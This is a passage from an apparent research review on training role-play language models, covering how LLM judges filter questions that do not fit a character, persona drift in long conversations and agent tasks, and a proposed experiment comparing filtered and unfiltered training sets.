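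Even with the full method, the three models missed 26% to 37% of known errors and 9% to 19% of unknown ones. GPT-4o, which the team tried only on Beethoven and Julius Caesar, caught all 110 unknown errors but missed 18 of the 110 known ones.

The benchmark also does not measure false alarms, because every question contains an error. A model that doubted everything would lose no points on unknown errors, and the prompt about a malicious questioner encourages this. The team had already turned the correct memories into questions to compare internal states, but does not report how often the models wrongly doubted those questions.

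### Judging from outside

A filter's judge reads the profile and the question and decides whether they fit, without having to play the character. RoleKE-Bench's scores therefore don't estimate how often a filter would catch a question that doesn't fit.

In this study, DeepSeek-V2 both played the characters and scored the replies. As a character, it detected 32.5% of known errors and 53.6% of unknown ones. As the scorer, it agreed with human labels on nearly all of 200 sampled replies. Scoring was easier because the prompt included the true memory, but the contrast suggests that a model can judge reliably when it is given the fact it needs.

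Models also do fairly well in other tests where they judge a character rather than play one. In CHARM, they recognised what a character would not know with 63% to 94% accuracy. In the experiments on overheard speech, Zhang asked six proprietary models whether a character could hear and understand what was said, and each was right in at least 96% of scenes. However, the input in those scenes listed the character's languages or marked the speech as inaudible. Even with this information, one open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, answered that the character understood the foreign speech in all 288 scenes. A judge with such a consistent misunderstanding would repeat the mistake throughout a dataset.

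Judges do worse when they must infer more. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a short dialogue and profiles of several possible speakers, and asked who was talking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. The team had removed dialogues that another model found easy, so a judge should do better on ordinary material. Models trained to reason did best, while fine-tuning on role-play data did not help and sometimes made models worse. The role-play models in RoleKE-Bench caught only 17% to 35% of known errors. A developer should probably choose a general reasoning model as the judge, even if a role-play model writes the replies.

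Human checks of language model judges in this field are encouraging but not strict. In *ArcANE* (2026), which tests whether characters fit the current stage of their story, people found the judge's decision plausible in 172 of 210 ratings. A plausible decision can still be wrong, and these judges scored replies rather than questions.

Benchmarks also leave out the hardest cases, which a filter still has to classify. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that all three checkers approved, and Tang and colleagues discarded questions where it was unclear whether the character could know the answer.

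### What the judge's mistakes cost

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 questions for a character, 300 of them unfit. Two judges each wrongly drop 10% of the fit questions, but one catches 90% of the unfit ones and the other only 60%.

| Filter | Fit questions kept | Unfit questions kept | Unfit share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Judge that catches 90% | 630 | 30 | 4.5% |
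| Judge that catches 60% | 630 | 120 | 16% |

In general, if a share m of the questions is unfit, and the judge catches a share c of those and wrongly drops a share d of the others, the unfit share afterwards is

m(1 − c) / [m(1 − c) + (1 − m)(1 − d)].

The share of unfit questions before filtering matters as much as the judge. TailorRPA's judge rated about 87% of randomly chosen questions as poor matches for its characters. With m = 0.87, even the better judge would keep 87 unfit questions and 117 fit ones, so 43% of those kept would be unfit. It therefore helps to search for questions related to the character before judging them.

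The harm from missed questions depends on how often the teacher breaks character. If it does so on half of the unfit questions, the better judge lets through 15 bad replies and the worse one 60.

The teacher may also fabricate details in reply to fit questions. If it does so 5% of the time, the 630 fit questions produce about 32 bad replies, twice the number of unfit questions that the better judge misses. A stricter test of fit would then help less than checking the replies for facts that aren't in the profile, such as the name of Pascoe's sister.

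Wrongly dropping 70 fit questions does little harm if they are a random selection, because the developer can collect more. It does more harm if they have something in common. Suppose 100 of the 700 fit questions are about tools and machinery, and a judge that tends to reject technical questions drops 60 of those and only 10 of the rest. The overall loss is still just 10%, but technical questions fall from 14% of the fit questions to 6%. The model playing Pascoe would then be trained on fewer questions about his lamp, the subject on which it ought to sound most like him.

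There is some evidence that strictness has this kind of drawback, although it comes from models playing characters. When Zhang added a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand, use of hidden speech fell by about 20 percentage points, but use of speech the character was allowed to repeat also fell, by 9 points.

If the teacher often breaks character, keeping an unfit question does more damage than dropping a fit one. But someone reading the training data can find bad replies there, not the questions that were dropped, so a developer should also read a sample of what the filter removed.

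### Characters who exist only in a profile

Zhang and colleagues chose famous characters whom models already know well, and their remedy can search a Wikipedia article about each one. Pascoe has no article, so a model playing him and asked to recall three true memories would have to make up anything beyond his five-line profile. If one of those memories included a shipmate, the next step might not flag the question about the navy as doubtful.

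A profile may not be enough even for characters from published novels. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini only a character profile and asked it multiple-choice questions with five options, one of which was to decline. It answered 36.4% of the answerable questions correctly and correctly declined 38.2% of the unanswerable ones. Adding passages found by ordinary search raised correct answers to 63.8% but lowered correct refusals to 10.0%, because the search also returned facts the character could not have known. Giving a judge the whole novel could cause a similar problem, unless the text also shows who knows what.

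For an invented character, the profile has to set the limits of what the character knows. *CharacterBench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 3,956 characters, defines a character's knowledge by the world that the profile describes. To test it, people picked a relevant detail from the profile, such as a setting in seventeenth-century England, and wrote a question that conflicted with it, such as whether the character is familiar with computers. Language models wrote many of the benchmark's other questions.

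The same method works for judging whether Pascoe would know Python, because his profile gives the year. Without the year, he could be a present-day keeper, and no judge could tell whether he knew it. A field for knowledge boundaries, like the one in the Kuaishou template, would let the character's creator settle such questions in advance.

Some premises would remain undecided. Whether Newton took his degree in 1665 is a matter of fact, but if a user asks Pascoe whether he still has the dog his sister gave him, and his profile doesn't mention a dog, the premise is neither true nor false. A judge that can only answer "fit" or "unfit" has to guess in such cases. It would be better to let it report whether the profile supports the premise, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

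## Persona consistency on questions unlike the training ones

Users can ask a role-play model questions that a suitability filter would have removed from its training data. A model trained only on questions that suit Robert Pascoe, a lighthouse keeper in 1856, will still get requests for Python programs and holiday plans.

How much a filter helps or hurts depends partly on how often users ask questions that don't fit the character. Suppose filtering lowers a model's rate of fabricated details and knowledge leaks from 5% to 3% on questions that fit, but raises it from 40% to 50% on questions that fit poorly, because the model wasn't trained on them. The filter then lowers the overall rate only if fewer than one in six of users' questions fit poorly.

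It is not known whether filtering makes a model worse at questions that fit its character poorly. The nearest evidence comes from studies of models playing characters in situations far from those their training or instructions prepared them for. These studies suggest that consistency depends on the range of situations a model has practised. But none of them compared training with and without a suitability filter, so they can't show that filtering reduces consistency.

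### A hundred questions about other things

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models descriptions of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and Mary Sibley, a witch in seventeenth-century Salem. The models, which had no extra training for these roles, played each character in two kinds of conversation, both just over 100 exchanges long. In one, an interviewer asked about the character's childhood, hopes and favourite books. In the other, the user made ordinary requests taken from a collection of real chats with language models, such as asking for a plan for four days in Lyon or the difference between coding in Python and in R.

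An LLM judge rated every reply from 1 to 5 for fit with the character's background, for style and for staying in role. All three ratings fell during the conversations. In the interviews, they were significantly below their starting level only near the end. With ordinary requests, they had dropped significantly by the seventh exchange and never recovered. Harder questions at the end are unlikely to explain the decline, because each conversation ran twice with the questions in a different order. The conversations also fitted within each model's context window.

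The team then cut the conversations off at ten points, from start to end, and asked a fixed set of test questions at each point. As the conversations went on, the characters' personalities moved away from their reference profiles and towards the personality of the same model when it had no character to play. Answers to questions about the character's own life and expertise also got worse, by about as much after an interview about the character as after ordinary requests.

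The models seem to have drifted back toward their default behavior. At the start, a data-mining tool found many word patterns that distinguished a character's replies from the plain model's, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful hunter Gaston. By the end, it found 41% fewer. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also report a trade-off between playing a character and following instructions, but part of it comes from the scoring. One test includes tasks such as converting a decimal number to binary, and the judge must prefer accuracy to consistency with the character. A reply in which Mary Sibley says she has never heard of binary would lose to one with the right digits, even though the first reply fits the character better. The judge's choices on this test also agreed only slightly with a human rater's (Cohen's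 kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement).

The team did no fine-tuning, so narrow role-play data can't explain the drift here. The experiment shows that ordinary requests pull a model out of character, and a strict filter would remove many such requests from training. A model playing Pascoe would then have little practice at staying in character when somebody asks about Lyon.

### Trained personas that fade in emails

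Training can keep a model in persona more consistently than a description of the persona does. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to be, for example, sarcastic, poetic or loving. These personas are styles for an AI assistant, with no historical period or life story, so they can be used to test whether a style lasts but not whether a character stays within what it could know.

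For each persona, the team wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model followed these statements while answering general questions and questions written to bring out the persona. The team then used direct preference optimisation, which ERABAL also used on pairs of replies, to train the small model to prefer these answers to its own. In a second stage, the team trained the small model on 12,000 of its own texts, in which it described its character or talked to a copy of itself.

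To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a reply which of 11 personas had produced it. The usual score for such a classifier is F1. For the sarcastic persona, precision P is the share of replies labelled sarcastic that the sarcastic model really wrote, and recall R is the share of that model's replies that received the label. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of this score over all the personas, so each persona counts equally.

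In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual helpful style, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". Adding the second of two training stages raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma and from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen. The second stage made the models much less likely to copy the neutral style of the previous reply.

The same models did far worse as agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. In a 2026 test with ten of the personas, each model received long instructions, a list of tools and a task, and worked through simulated tool results until it sent an email. The classifier's macro-F1 on the email bodies was between 0.29 and 0.55, down from 0.94 for Llama, 0.91 for Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen on single chat replies. Guessing would score about 0.09 on the emails.

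The size of the drop varied widely between personas, which an average does not show. For instance, a macro-F1 of 0.42 could come from ten personas that had all dropped to 0.42, or from two that still scored 0.9 and eight that scored 0.3.

Most of the persona loss came from working as an agent, and a smaller part from the email format. When the models drafted an email without the tools and the agent instructions, they kept much more of their personas. This makes it unlikely that the loss was mainly an error by the classifier, which had learned from chat replies and might classify emails poorly. A model trained to play Pascoe in chat might also stop sounding like him when a game has it write his Christmas letter as one step in a longer task.

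### Strangers, new topics and invented people

In *When Harry Meets Superman*, Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim (2025) varied who a character talks to. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on film dialogue with short biographies of both speakers, and compared it with the same model prompted without fine-tuning. Some characters talked to a partner from their own film and others to a stranger, as when Harry from *When Harry Met Sally* talks to Superman. They also had a language model invent biographies of ordinary people who appear in no film.

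A judge model fine-tuned on film dialogue read each eight-turn conversation and tried to pick the speaker's biography out of three similar ones, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. For conversations by the fine-tuned role-play model, the judge was right 70.3% of the time when the partners belonged together and 49.6% when they did not. Its accuracy was almost the same on unfamiliar topics (56.1%) as on familiar ones (56.6%). But the topics were ones such as war, on which anyone can have a view, so this result is weak evidence about questions that a character could not answer.

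The effect of unfamiliar partners is also smaller than it looks. The judge could see both the partner's biography and lines in some conditions, and neither in others. The table shows the percentage of speakers the judge identified.

| Speakers | Prompt only: partner shown | Prompt only: partner hidden | Fine-tuned: partner shown | Fine-tuned: partner hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same film | 88.2 | 73.7 | 83.0 | 58.7 |
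| Different films | 70.1 | 72.2 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| Film character and invented person | 65.7 | 73.0 | 40.7 | 43.5 |
| Two invented people | 82.4 | 78.6 | 59.1 | 41.5 |

When the judge could not see the partner, the fine-tuned model's film characters were nearly as recognisable with a stranger as with someone from their own film. The difference was large only when the judge could see the partner, probably because two biographies from the same film mention the same people and events. Much of the apparent drop therefore comes from the judge losing that clue rather than from the model portraying the characters less faithfully.

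The results are more worrying for invented people, a group that includes Pascoe. With the partner hidden, fine-tuning lowered recognition by 15 points for characters from the same film, but by 37 points for pairs of invented people, who were unlike anyone in the training data. In the mixed pairs, the judge identified the fine-tuned model's film characters 56.5% of the time and its invented people only 30.6% of the time, no better than guessing.

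Some of this loss is an improvement in the writing, because the prompted model tended to copy from the biography. Rare words from the biographies appeared in its dialogue at a rate of 40.7%, compared with 5.2% after fine-tuning and 5.8% in the original film scripts. A prompted Pascoe might keep mentioning that he used to make barrels, which would make him easy to identify but repetitive. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures deeper traits. That is plausible for the film characters but hard to argue for invented people whom the judge could barely tell apart.

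### More data of the same kind

In *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 11 models on about 5,000 conversations between English-speaking users and characters based on real people, such as the philosopher Nietzsche. They then tested the models on conversations with users from five other language backgrounds, with fictional characters, and with longer or reworded dialogue. LLM judges generally gave lower scores the more the test material differed from the training material.

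To compare training methods, the team used mutual information, I, which measures how much the prompt reveals about the reply:

score = I(prompt; model's reply) − I(prompt; reference reply).

A negative score means the model's replies depend less on the user, the character and the conversation than good replies do. The fine-tuned Llama model scored −0.05 on material like its training data and −0.37 with Chinese-speaking users. But it scored slightly better with film characters (−0.03) than with the real people it had trained on, so an unfamiliar kind of character does not always lower the score.

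Li and colleagues then added about 3,000 conversations that a larger model had generated from the existing ones. The average score over all the tests barely changed, going from −0.057 to −0.062 for a small Qwen model and from −0.093 to −0.091 for Llama. They argue that extra data help only when a developer knows in advance what users and characters will come up. Reinforcement learning raised the averages modestly, to −0.041 for Qwen and −0.087 for Llama.

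Each test conversation ends with a question written to suit both the user and the character, so the experiment doesn't cover out-of-persona questions. By analogy, though, replacing every discarded training question with one that passes the filter may do little to improve the model's answers to the kinds of question that fail it.

### The case for clean examples

The same studies also offer some support for filtering. A model may stay in character better on new questions if its training examples are all clearly in character, because replies that break character would make the persona less distinct. Maiya and colleagues report, without giving figures, that a model can learn a persona from far fewer examples when the questions are written to bring it out. When users told the models to drop any role-play, those trained on a persona also kept it better on average than those that were only given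 instructions.

The second stage of training is the best evidence for this view. It used only conversational text that the model had written in character, yet macro-F1 on the agents' emails rose from 0.18–0.26 to 0.29–0.55. Some of a character evidently carries over to situations that the training data don't include.

This argument works better for voice than for knowledge. A sarcastic assistant can be sarcastic about anything, including Python, but Pascoe has to withhold knowledge the model has. Strengthening his character might only make him explain the code in shorter, plainer sentences. The training also kept general questions with those written for the persona, so it is closer to a loose filter than a strict one.

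### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would be to train the same model to play the same characters, using different selections of training questions. TailorRPA came closest to this but did not isolate the effect of its filter.

The experiment could use 60 characters from different periods and occupations, with 20 of them kept for testing. Some should be present-day programmers, so that a model can't succeed by always refusing to write Python. The developer would pair the other 40 with questions at random and have a judge grade the fit. The teacher would answer each pair once, so that a pair in two training sets has the same reply in both. The three sets would be equal in size:

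- Unfiltered: a random sample of all the pairs.
- Filtered: only pairs that the judge considers a good fit.
- Refusal-augmented: five parts filtered pairs to one part unsuitable questions, with in-character refusals or corrections that people have checked.

Every model would then answer new questions of all four kinds, and each kind needs its own measure of failure.

| Kind of question | What counts as a failure |
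|---|---|
| Fitting | The character refuses, or gets wrong something they should know |
| Missing detail | The reply contradicts the profile or an earlier reply, or the character claims not to know something they must know |
| Outside the character's world | The reply contains a knowledge leak |
| False premise | The character accepts the premise |

Testers should ask the questions in a fresh chat, after 50 ordinary requests, and during an agent's task, because a character that holds in the first setting may not hold in the others. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between leak rates of 20% and 25% would require about 1,100 questions of that kind for each model. The test would also need several training runs per training set to rule out luck.

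If training only on questions that fit the character makes the persona more consistent, the filtered model should beat the unfiltered one even on questions outside the character's world. If practice with those outside questions matters more, the filtered model should do better on fitting questions but worse on outside ones. If the model mainly needs examples of good refusals, only training on the refusal-augmented set should greatly reduce leaks of knowledge the character shouldn't have.

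The benefit of filtering depends on the teacher, so the developer should repeat the experiment with one teacher that often breaks character and one that rarely does.
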